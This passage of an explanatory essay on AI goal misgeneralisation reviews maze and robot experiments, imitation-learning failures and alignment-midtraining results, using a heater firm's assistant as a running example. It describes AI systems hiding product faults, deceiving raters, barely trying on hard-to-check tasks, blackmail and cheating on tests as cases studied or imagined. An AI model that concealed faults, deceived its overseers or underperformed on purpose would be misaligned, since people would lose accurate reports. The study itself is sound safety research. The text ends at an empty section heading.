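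Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It tests whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of one of a range of possible goals or by some arbitrary rule. If a goal explains the path better but the agent earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent heading for the target's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point changed, the probability was about 7 per cent. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and researchers have to specify the possible goals in advance.

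A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent had failed to learn what a coin looks like away from a wall, which would be a gap in skill rather than a problem with its goal. The experiments do not fully exclude this, because the agents that did well had seen moved coins during training. Their success does not show that the original agent could already recognise one. With a language model, a more explicit prompt can help to distinguish a gap in skill from a problem with the goal.

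### Why the transcripts cannot settle the goal

The fault-reporting assistant could have learned from its chats either to "disclose faults" or to "avoid complaints from this customer". A customer whose heater will not switch off will complain if the assistant is evasive, so both rules lead to the same honest answer. The table shows what each rule would lead to in other situations.

| New situation | Distance from the chats | "Disclose faults" | "Avoid complaints from this customer" |
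|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call in Spanish about an overheating kettle | Far in product, language and medium | Warn the caller | Warn the caller |
| Chat with a contented owner of the faulty heater, who asks only about a late delivery | Near | Mention the thermostat | Say nothing |
| Report to the regulator | Near in subject, far in purpose | List the thermostat | No reason to list it |

The two rules agree in the phone call, which is far from training on several dimensions, but disagree in an ordinary chat about the same heater. Distance from training might predict how fluent the assistant's Spanish is, but it does not predict where the rules disagree.

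More transcripts of the same kind would not help. For an ideal statistical learner, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)],

where A and B are the two rules. If both rules make every transcript equally likely, the last ratio is 1, whether the firm has ten transcripts or ten million. The learner's preference between the rules stays where it began. Now suppose the firm adds a chat with a contented customer in which the assistant mentions the fault. If rule A makes that reply 90 per cent likely and rule B makes it 10 per cent likely, this one transcript multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. Neural networks do not literally apply Bayes' rule, but they have the same evidence to learn from.

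*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result, that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training could still produce honest agents most of the time. Developers can also use information other than behavioural feedback. For example, researchers working on model spec midtraining have used written explanations to steer models towards one of two values that fit the same examples.

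Research on human transfer offers little guidance on this point, because the experimenter normally sets the goal and measures skill. If a boy in Judd's experiment had deliberately missed the target, Judd would have recorded him as a poor shot. Hartshorne and May's tests of children's honesty are an exception.

### Predicting goals from training history

To test how well training history predicts an agent's goals, Brown and Young trained small neural networks to find an object in 8 × 8 mazes, using only an image of the maze. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which made 12 possible goals. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, up to 200 steps.

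Twelve agents each learned to pursue one object. The researchers then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, bringing the total to 108.

For the test, they put two objects in each maze, a situation these agents had never faced, and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 24 × 23/2 = 276 pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

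The agents' choices between pairs of objects were mostly coherent, even though nothing in training determined how they should choose. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score s and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). After fitting the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, they correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73 per cent of the rest. That figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting second object.

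Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued other crosses, although one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued other red objects. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, even though neither had earned a reward in the second stage.

Shape may matter less in other settings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. A developer therefore could not have predicted the result from a general rule about which features matter.

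### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with a few numbers in place of the agent's whole network. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by its features, such as "red" and "cross".
2. Give each feature a value, and add up an object's feature values to get its total value, v. The predicted probability that an agent will go to the object, when the only alternative is to reach nothing, is 1/(1 + e^−v).
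3. Simulate the first stage of training by raising the values of the goal's features in small steps. More salient features gain value faster.
4. Continue until the goal's total value levels off.
5. Begin the second stage with the values left by the first, and repeat the process for the new goal.
6. Use the final values to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

In symbols, v = φ · Sw. Here φ lists the object's features, w contains ten hidden ("latent") variables, and the matrix S describes how salient the features are and how training on one affects another. Each simulated step changes w by

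(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ,

where σ(v) is the probability in step 2 and τ allows for imperfect pursuit of the goal. The change reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so that is where the goal's value levels off. Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a shared starting value to their agents' behaviour. These come to 57 numbers, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million.

A simplified calculation shows how this can explain the agents' preferences. The fitted strengths were about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, and 1/τ was about 1.43. If all values start at zero and training on one feature does not affect any other, the goal's two features share the 1.43 in proportion to their strengths.

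| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so a red cross starts at 0.81 and needs to gain only 0.62. Cross gets about two-thirds of that gain and ends at less than half the value it has for an agent trained on the red cross alone. Diamond keeps its value because the second stage doesn't reduce it. Brown and Young observed all these effects in their real agents. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning *blocking*, where an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward.

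The full method correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 87.71 per cent of cases. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct in 77.28 per cent, so the agents' earlier training mattered. The order of the stages mattered much less, since a version that ignored it was correct in 87.10 per cent. After Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two.

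These results provide weights estimated from behaviour, which Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy lacks. The weights do not always match what a person would expect. A solid diamond and a hollow one look alike to people, but training on one had almost no effect on the fitted value of the other. The solid diamond was much closer to a solid circle, perhaps because the network was sensitive to whether a shape was filled in. A human rater would probably have misjudged this distance, even with only 24 simple objects to compare.

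Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point per agent. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The danger of a fault and the drawbacks of admitting it may not add up this way, and nobody has a short list of features for everything a language model might value. The maze results also cannot explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a language model misbehave in unrelated tasks.

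If blocking does occur in language models, though, it would be a problem for the heater firm. Suppose earlier training had strongly reinforced pleasing the user. Honest answers also please the user in the firm's chats, so the old goal could account for most of the reward, and the firm's training could then do little to reinforce honesty. The firm would see excellent transcripts and could wrongly conclude that its training had taught honesty.

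### Finding the situations where goals part

Developers could reduce the problem by looking for situations where a wrong goal produces bad results, and training on those. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed when this would work. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue a substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true one. For example, a mouse that is meant to find cheese in a maze might instead learn to go to the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is then usually distinguishing.

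Standard RL maximises the average score over the training levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most 0.01 from its average score. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, that mouse passes. If 90 per cent of levels are distinguishing after deployment, and going to the corner loses more than 0.5 in each, the average loss is more than 0.45. By the first theorem, such an agent can pass training whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the margin for error, but the theorem doesn't establish that training will produce one.

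*Regret* is the gap between an agent's score and the best achievable score. The alternative objective, *minimax regret*, is to minimise this gap on the levels where it is largest. A mouse that ignores the cheese then faces levels with the cheese far from the corner, where its regret is over 0.5 instead of 0.01. By the second theorem, an agent within 0.02 of the best possible result on this objective will be within 0.02 of the best score after deployment, however common distinguishing levels become.

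This guarantee requires developers to be able to train on every kind of level the agent might face and to reward the right behaviour in each. It also assumes that training gets close to the objective, which current methods do not always do. In the maze with cheese in the corner, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended one. Methods that selected high-regret levels needed 1 per cent or less. But in a harder game with keys and chests, one of these methods did worse than standard training because it poorly estimated the best achievable score.

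The percentages also vary between tasks, so it is hard to say in general how much variety is enough. Two per cent was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, and about 1 per cent was enough for standard training in another maze, where the mouse could have learned to go to a dish instead of the cheese. Standard training needed ten times as much when the substitute goal was a corner.

The heater firm could apply the idea by searching for jobs in which the assistant's disclosures fall furthest short of what an honest expert would write. This works only if somebody can recognise the missing thermostat, because otherwise the method has no reliable score to use. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes the challenge as making models behave well "for the right reasons", so that people can trust them in situations where checking is impossible.

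### The case that skill carries further

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that skills generally carry over further than goals. In his account, an AI can learn to reason accurately and plan well from many different tasks, because these skills have a simple logical structure. Training therefore tends to produce general competence. Nothing similar draws an AI towards the goal its developers want, because competence is useful for almost any goal. Soares expects that AI systems will at some point become competent far beyond the situations they trained on, a change he calls a "sharp left turn", and that they will then stop behaving well.

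His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced appetites for food and sex that helped them do so. Although people now understand reproduction well enough to pursue it deliberately, they invented contraception. Their skills carried over to a new environment, but they never adopted the "goal" of natural selection.

This is a single case, and Soares accepts that human developers have an advantage over natural selection, which could not foresee the problem or change its methods. In the online discussion *will capabilities generalise more*, one participant objects that what a person learns during life is a better comparison for AI training. People come to value things through reward, but they do not generally make reward itself their goal. This makes the result of training harder to predict from the training signal, but does not clearly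 favour either side.

Soares's claim is also hard to test before the change he predicts. He thinks an AI's correct answers to moral questions are weak evidence about its goals, since it can know what people want without acting on it. That is reasonable, but it rules out one of the easiest tests. He concedes that sceptics may not be convinced until it is too late.

A more direct argument is that an agent's surroundings give it feedback on errors of skill but not on errors of goal. Suppose the assistant puts a serial number in the wrong field and the regulator's software rejects the form. Whatever its goal, the assistant can see and fix the error as long as it needs to file the report. If it leaves out the thermostat fault, the software accepts the form. The assistant might notice that it habitually omits faults, but it would have a reason to change only if the habit conflicted with another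 of its goals.

This argument works best for skills that get quick feedback. If the assistant misjudges which faults are dangerous, it gets no error message, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AIs seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. Poor feedback can therefore harm skills too, although it is hard to tell from the outside whether these AIs lack the ability or are not using it.

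People can also provide feedback on goals. A participant in *will capabilities generalise more* argues that training on human preferences corrects goals much as other training data corrects beliefs. Another replies that the training signal doesn't capture what people really want, because an AI can earn higher ratings by deceiving the raters. The two kinds of feedback do differ in this way, since a report may satisfy its reader because it is persuasive, while whether a bridge stands up doesn't depend on how persuasive its designer is. How much this matters depends on how well the raters can check the AI's work.

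### The case that intent carries further

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His central claim is that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. He points out that developers can often build a reward model by adding a small component to a large language model, which suggests that the language model already has most of the necessary understanding.

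Some evidence suggests that judgement carries over well. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that a reward model trained on easier mathematics problems could usefully score answers to harder ones. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared how well answers were judged by a separate reward model and by the preferences implied by a model trained directly to give preferred answers. The separate reward model generalised better when the data changed. Across five changes, the accuracy of the implied preferences fell by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most.

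Those studies tested judgements of answers, not the goals of agents. The reward models in the GENIES benchmark did much worse on questions that exposed a mistaken rule. In CoinRun, the critic, the part of the agent that judged situations, had also failed to learn the value of the coin. Language models have learned far more about human values than the CoinRun critic learned about coins, so Millidge's argument is stronger for them, but an agent that can judge well may not act on its judgement.

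Millidge also argues that an AI can handle uncertainty about values by assuming that anything doubtful is bad. This would help only if the AI recognised its uncertainty. The CoinRun agent, for example, did not stop when the coin moved. Caution can also lead to the wrong action, because an assistant unsure whether to report a fault might treat disclosure as the risky choice and not mention the thermostat.

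He also argues that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, as with a mathematical proof. That is less true of a safety report. A regulator can check every statement in it and still not know which complaints are missing. To find them, the regulator might have to search the whole database, which is most of the work of writing the report.

His remaining arguments are about people. He thinks most human problems come from people not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and rarely from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. This comparison supports the claim that preferences can develop early and apply to new situations, which Brown and Young also found in their agents. But it does not show that those preferences will be the intended ones, since a child may clearly want something the parents do not.

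Soares and Millidge disagree partly because they mean different things by alignment. Millidge mostly discusses whether an AI can understand and apply human values, and Soares discusses whether those values govern what it does. Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent, and that an agent trained hard against a reward model may find flaws in it. Soares expects AIs to do well on tests of moral knowledge.

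Millidge and Soares still disagree about whether training can reliably make a model act on its knowledge. Recent work at Anthropic gives Millidge's side some support. AI agents searched for ways to reduce failures such as deception in a model. The best method for reducing deception also made the model safer in a separate audit with longer conversations, and it worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Good conduct can therefore survive some changes in situation and model size. Soares's prediction concerns a much greater increase in competence, so this result does not refute it.

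A developer can test whether goals and skills carry over separately in a particular agent without settling that dispute. The heater firm could give the assistant increasingly unfamiliar jobs and score each one separately for competence and honest disclosure. In some jobs honesty would cost the firm nothing, and in others, equally unfamiliar, it would lead to a recall. If disclosure fell only when competence did, whether or not honesty would lead to a recall, a single scale of distance from training would be enough to describe that assistant. If disclosure fell in the recall jobs while the work stayed good, the firm would need to know what the assistant was pursuing as well as how far the job was from its training.

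## Does behaviour learned by imitation fade with distance?

If learning carries over only through elements that situations share, an agent trained by imitation should do worse as situations become less like its demonstrations. If agents can learn principles, the decline should be less regular, and the agent should handle some unfamiliar-looking situations without trouble. Recent experiments on programming, robots and AI conduct let us compare these predictions. But imitation can also fail in situations that start out exactly like training, for two long-studied reasons.

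### Errors that compound

As the misfiled thermostat complaints illustrated, one mistake can lead an imitation-trained agent into situations the expert never reached, where it is likely to make more. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

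J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost, T is the number of steps, and ε is the agent's chance of making a mistake at each step in situations the expert reaches. If each mistake costs 1 and ε is 0.01, the agent could make up to 4 extra mistakes in 20 steps and up to 16 in 40. This is a worst case. Some tasks do reach it, but in others, including some Atari games, researchers have found that the extra cost does not grow with length at all.

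The same paper proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). Developers train the agent on demonstrations, let it act, and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reached. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the agent and repeat. For example, an employee of the heater firm could open the assistant's half-finished reports, including one where it had put the thermostat complaints in the wrong folder, and show it how to continue.

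After enough rounds, the extra loss is roughly uTε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 2 and ε = 0.01, the extra loss is roughly 0.4 for 20 steps and 0.8 for 40. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

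DAgger needs an expert who can recognise the right action, which is difficult if the problem is a complaint nobody has noticed. It also covers only the kinds of job the agent does during training. If the firm used it only on customer chats, the assistant would learn to recover from its mistakes in chats but would get no practice at filing reports.

Errors can compound faster in robots than in agents that choose among separate options, such as words, where growth is at most polynomial. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in physical control, errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even in systems that seem easy to control. In that paper's experiments, errors compounded less when the policy committed to several actions at a time, a method known as action chunking. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent compounding.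 *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both remedies. But if the system is unstable, no method that relies only on recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

Language models face the same problem, known as *exposure bias*, because each word they write becomes part of the text they continue. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a quadratic worst case for models that imitate a stronger model's reasoning. A common remedy, *on-policy distillation*, resembles DAgger in that the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies a target for each step. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to compressed models. It isn't always necessary, since *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on text written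 by the teachers could do about as well.

Broad earlier training also seems to help agents recover when they stray from demonstrated behaviour. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent trained on 300 human demonstrations to cross an island in a video game. It failed in about 10 per cent of attempts when it had first learned from 9,875 hours of general play, compared with about 20 per cent without that earlier training. The agent with the broader training was often better at correcting its course after leaving the demonstrated routes.

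### Copying the wrong cause

An imitator may also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies the expert's reason for acting. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well, but when it drives the car itself, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. If the dashboard is hidden, the model has to learn from the view of the road, and it drives better.

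They reproduced the effect in Atari games by showing the player's previous action as a number on the screen. In Pong, agents that saw the number predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored lower when they played. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A model that saw the car's recent path predicted unseen demonstrations better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

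The heater firm could cause the same problem by accident. Suppose its software marks a chat "safety issue" as soon as an employee warns the customer, and the marker appears in the training transcripts. The assistant might learn to give safety advice when the marker is present. It would do well on other recorded chats, but in a live chat the marker would not appear until someone gave a warning, so the assistant might never give one. This could happen even if the product, customer and question were all the same as in training.

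As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose testing which inputs matter. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. They train one network that can act on any of these sets. To find the best set, they either let the network act and measure its reward, or ask an expert about situations where the sets lead to different actions. The second method needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger.

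Later researchers have tried to avoid needing an expert or a reward. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) discourages a policy from relying on a single object in an image. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) looks for misleading inputs by changing the agent's starting situation. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) has the agent plan before each action. In three simulated control tasks, planning removed all the harm from a misleading input that was present in training but absent in the test.

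RL can suffer from the same confusion when its rewards come from a model of human preferences. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which such models learned the wrong reward even from many human comparisons.

Compounding error and causal confusion both complicate the idea that imitated behaviour simply fades with distance from training. Compounding error means that an agent's own mistakes can take it further from the situations it was trained on during a task. Causal confusion can make it fail after a change that a person would consider trivial. A test of whether imitation fades therefore has to control what changes between training and the new situation.

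### The Generalization Spectrum

The clearest such test is the Generalization Spectrum, which Zhang and colleagues built from 64 competitive programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on these problems and tested it at five levels. The similarity scores compare the wording of each test problem with that of its training problem.

| Level | Test problem | Similarity of wording |
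|---|---|---|
| D0 | The training problem itself | – |
| D1 | The same problem, but the solution must be in C++ instead of Python | 1.000 |
| D2 | The same problem with a new story | 0.513 |
| D3 | A different problem from the same family of methods | 0.373 |
| D4 | A recent problem with no intended connection | 0.346 |

In one training problem, a girl crosses a maze two cells wide while cells turn to lava and back. In the D2 version, a maintenance trolley travels along two parallel railway lines while sections close and reopen. The same program solves both. The D3 problem also involves finding routes, but the task is to work out how many buses somebody needs to get from one city to another.

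A method that learns the training problems better has more to transfer, so Zhang and colleagues compared methods at points in training when their models solved about the same share of those problems. The table shows the results when that share was about 70%. Gains over the untrained model are in brackets, and some don't exactly match the scores shown because of rounding.

| Training | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
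|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 0.69 | 0.44 (+0.20) | 0.29 (0.00) | 0.18 (−0.06) | 0.20 (−0.02) |
| Imitating the model's own correct solutions | 0.71 | 0.40 (+0.16) | 0.31 (+0.02) | 0.31 (+0.07) | 0.33 (+0.11) |
| RL | 0.71 | 0.63 (+0.38) | 0.43 (+0.14) | 0.32 (+0.08) | 0.34 (+0.12) |

The model that imitated reference solutions lost its whole advantage once the story changed, and did slightly worse than the untrained model at the two farthest levels. RL improved performance at every level, though more at D4 than at D3.

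Errors in the programs help explain the difference. At D1, an average of 17.6 per cent of the imitation-trained model's programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5 per cent after RL. Imitating Python solutions seems to have interfered with the model's ability to write C++. At D2, it often chose an unsuitable method. In a sample of failed programs, Zhang and colleagues counted 177 such errors before any training, 172 after imitation and 125 after RL. On the original stories, imitation cut these errors from 116 to 62. The model learned to choose better methods, but mostly for problems it could recognise from their wording.

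To summarise how a method's gains are distributed, Zhang and colleagues use a *near–far gap*. They first divide each gain by the most the model could have gained. For imitation at D1, this is 0.20/(1 − 0.24), or 26.3 per cent. They then average the results for D1 and D2 and subtract the average for D3 and D4:

- Imitating reference solutions: (26.3 + 0.0)/2 − (−7.9 − 2.6)/2 = 18.4 points
- RL: (50.5 + 19.9)/2 − (11.1 + 15.5)/2 = 21.9 points

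RL did better at all four levels, but it has the larger gap because its near gains were so large. The gap shows where a method's gains are concentrated, but not which method a developer should prefer.

Behaviour learned by imitation does not always fade with distance. The model that imitated its own correct solutions did almost as well as RL at D3 and D4, and applying the formula to its rounded scores gives a gap of about zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it matters how much the demonstrations differ from what the model would have written anyway. A model that imitated solutions from a different AI, which were the least like its own, did worst at D3 and D4. Keeping only solutions that pass the tests also uses the same information as an RL reward, so training on a model's own correct solutions is partway between imitation and RL.

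The model could also use an example without further training. When the prompt included the matching training problem and its solution, the model scored 0.57 at D1 and 0.63 at D2, but only 0.17 and 0.10 at the far levels. In a related test, it scored 64 per cent at D2 when given only the example's code. Adding a note that the two problems had the same solution logic raised this to 72 per cent, and also adding an outline of the method raised it to 80 per cent. Gick and Holyoak's students also did better after a hint that an earlier story was relevant. At D3 and D4, where no training problem had the same solution, neither addition helped much.

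Hints during RL training, by contrast, sped up learning on the training problems but reduced far transfer. With hints, the model solved 60 per cent of the training problems after 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but it then scored 0.22 or 0.23 at D3, compared with 0.33 after ordinary RL.

These results come from one field and mainly from one small model. With 64 problems per level, the fall of 0.06 at D3 amounts to fewer than four problems. A different model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, with RL ahead at the near levels. But in another run with 256 training problems, the methods converged at D3 and D4. The evidence that RL does better near the training problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it transfers farther.

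### Robots in new homes and with new objects

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn largely by imitating demonstrations in which a person controls the robot.

The company Physical Intelligence tested an imitation-trained robot in three real homes that were not in its training data. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robot could put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in roughly 100 homes. In mock homes, performance generally improved as the number of training locations rose from 3 to 104. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as a version trained in the test homes.

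This also depended on other data. Models trained only on data from mobile robots did much worse, even if that data included the test homes. New kinds of object were also harder than new examples of familiar kinds. Without training on images and text from the web, the model was significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, but its performance on whole household tasks did not change significantly.

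Tests that separate different kinds of change give more mixed results. *H-VLA* (2026) compares several policies on a two-armed robot, with 50 demonstrations per task. *Juno* (2026) describes a robot that learned from 60 demonstrations to put a red cube in a blue bowl. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tests twelve policies for humanoid robots that must move around and handle objects.

| Change | Policy | Success in familiar conditions | Success after the change | Source |
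|---|---|---|---|---|
| New object positions | π0 | 83% | 31% | *H-VLA* |
| New scenes or objects | π0 | 83% | 44% | *H-VLA* |
| New object positions | H-VLA | 93% | 83% | *H-VLA* |
| New scenes or objects | H-VLA | 93% | 66% | *H-VLA* |
| New background | Juno | – | 75% | *Juno* |
| New height | Juno | – | 70% | *Juno* |
| New height and object | Juno | – | 70% | *Juno* |
| New tasks | XR-1 | 80.2% | 25.2% | *LocoManiLab* |
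| New tasks in new scenes | DM0.5 (the best) | – | 15.5% | *LocoManiLab* |

Success rates from different papers are not comparable, because the tasks and robots differ, but *H-VLA* reports results for three policies. Its own policy had a lower success rate with new scenes or objects than with new positions. The opposite was true of π0 and π0.5, with π0.5 succeeding 31 per cent of the time on new positions and 50 per cent on new scenes or objects. No single ranking of these changes by distance could therefore predict the results for all three policies.

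Adding a second change does not always lower the success rate further. Juno succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at a new height, and in 14 of 20 when the object was also new. With so few attempts, the new object could have made the task moderately harder without a visible drop in success.

Newer policies handle modest changes better. *WLA³* (2026) reports 81.9 per cent success with new placements, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 points above π0.5. In *World Pilot* (2026), the best policy lost at most 20 points when objects changed in shape or position, while the others lost 25 to 50.

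*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of tests based on the taxonomy of visual, semantic and behavioural changes. The researchers tested three openly available models on 55 variations of four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. The models generally handled purely visual changes better than changes that required new movements, except when the camera angle was new. They mostly handled changes in the instruction poorly, despite being built on language models.

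Gao and colleagues also checked whether models that did well on one kind of change did well on others. The average correlation was 0.84 between different visual changes, but 0.02 between changes in different categories. These figures are rough because only a few models were compared, but they suggest that a robot's success with a new tablecloth is a poor predictor of its success with a new movement.

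How far a task is from training also depends on which data the agent was trained on. *OpenRUA* (2026) describes an AI agent that controls a robot by writing programs, without a policy learned from robot demonstrations. The agent had not trained on the benchmark's training data, and it succeeded about as often on multi-step tasks that appear in that data (26.3 per cent) as on those that do not (28.1 per cent).

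Physical Intelligence's model *π0.7* (2026) folded laundry with a type of robot for which it had no folding data. According to The Decoder's *Physical intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it succeeded with T-shirts 80 per cent of the time, about as often as experienced human operators on their first attempts with that robot. The model had already learned to fold, so the test was near transfer in the task and far transfer only in the robot used for it.

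### From skill to intent

The programmers' tests and the robot trials measured whether a model could do a job. Imitation can also fail to teach the intended behaviour to a model that is clearly competent. In the video-game experiment by Jelley and colleagues, three pads launched players off the island, and the researchers wanted the agent always to use the same one. After imitation training, it reached a pad in 89 per cent of attempts but used all three, as the people in the demonstrations had. RL based on preferences between attempts then taught it to use the chosen pad consistently. The original problem came from the demonstrations, which did not single out the pad the researchers wanted, and not from distance.

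OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak et al., 2026) gives more direct evidence on how conduct changes with distance. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between pre-training and the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant or agent. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well in fictional scenarios, and another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. The third skipped this stage.

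All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning. None had safety training, which could have hidden the effects of the documents. Their general abilities were about the same. The researchers tested conduct in three settings:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** The model chose between good and bad conduct in fictional scenarios. Some of these questions had been the starting point for the training documents, while others came from a textbook on AI safety.
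- **Chat.** Seven tests covered matters such as deception, blackmail and removing safety checks.
- **Agent tasks.** The tests looked for secret rule-breaking, and for cheating on programming problems that had no honest solution.

On the multiple-choice questions, the version trained on documents about good AIs did best and the version trained on documents about bad ones did worst. The difference was smaller on the textbook questions, which were slightly less like the documents. In chat, these two versions scored similarly on five of the seven tests. The good-AI version did better on the blackmail test, but the bad-AI version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On the agent tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

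The chat results do not quite fit this apparent steady decline. If the documents' influence had faded, both versions should have behaved like the one that skipped midtraining. But both matched or beat it on every chat test, and did much better on two. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made AI alignment more prominent to the model, which could have helped it learn good conduct during RL. If so, the documents' topic carried over to chat better than the behaviour they depicted.

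RL may also have hidden the documents' influence. The models' behaviour improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, even though they were being rewarded for solving problems. The three settings differed in format, content and available actions, so the study cannot isolate which difference weakened the effect. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says that using other kinds of documents, using more documents or training earlier might work better. The researchers also did not control for whether the models recognised the tests.

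The documents described other AIs and did not demonstrate the model's own actions, so this was not imitation training in the usual sense. Some other chat-format training, such as training on Anthropic's examples of ethical advice, has affected how agents act, so good conduct can carry over from text to action.

### Where distance predicts the result

Performance tends to fall when an agent with narrow training faces new tasks, as it did for the humanoid robots. It also tends to fall when a model learns by imitating solutions unlike its own and the wording then changes. Broad training can remove much of this drop, at least for changes like those it covered. A developer can use these patterns to decide where to test first, even without an exact measure of distance.

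The size of the fall is harder to predict. In the Generalization Spectrum, the share of problems that the imitation-trained model solved fell from 0.69 to 0.44 at D1, the largest drop between any two neighbouring levels. Measuring distance by similarity of wording would not explain this drop, because the text of the D1 problems is identical to that used in training. Measuring it by the required output would, since the programs had to be in another language. But that measure would wrongly predict little trouble at D2, where the model's remaining gain disappeared even though the same Python programs still worked.

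The effect of fading on an agent's conduct also depends on how the agent behaved before training. If the heater firm's assistant was already honest before the firm trained it, fading would do little harm. If the firm's transcripts had accidentally taught it to play down faults, fading could help. The firm therefore needs to compare the assistant's behaviour outside chats with both its behaviour in chats and the original model's behaviour.

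The firm could then test separately some of the changes that the OpenAI study combined. One test would give the assistant the same thermostat complaints in different formats, such as multiple-choice questions, chats and filing tasks, with nothing at stake for the firm. Another would keep the format the same and vary only how much the firm stood to lose by admitting the fault. If honesty fell only in the first test, the firm would need more varied formats in its training, but adding them would probably not help if honesty fell only in the second.

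## Do learned principles carry intent further than similar examples?

To prepare its assistant for safety reports, the heater firm could collect either more examples that look like reports or examples from any field that involve the same reason for honesty. The first kind should work better if surface likeness determines what carries over, and the second if a shared principle does, even when the examples are about medicines or bridges. Researchers have made comparisons like this, first for skill in mathematics and then for the conduct of AI agents.

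### Same topic or same method

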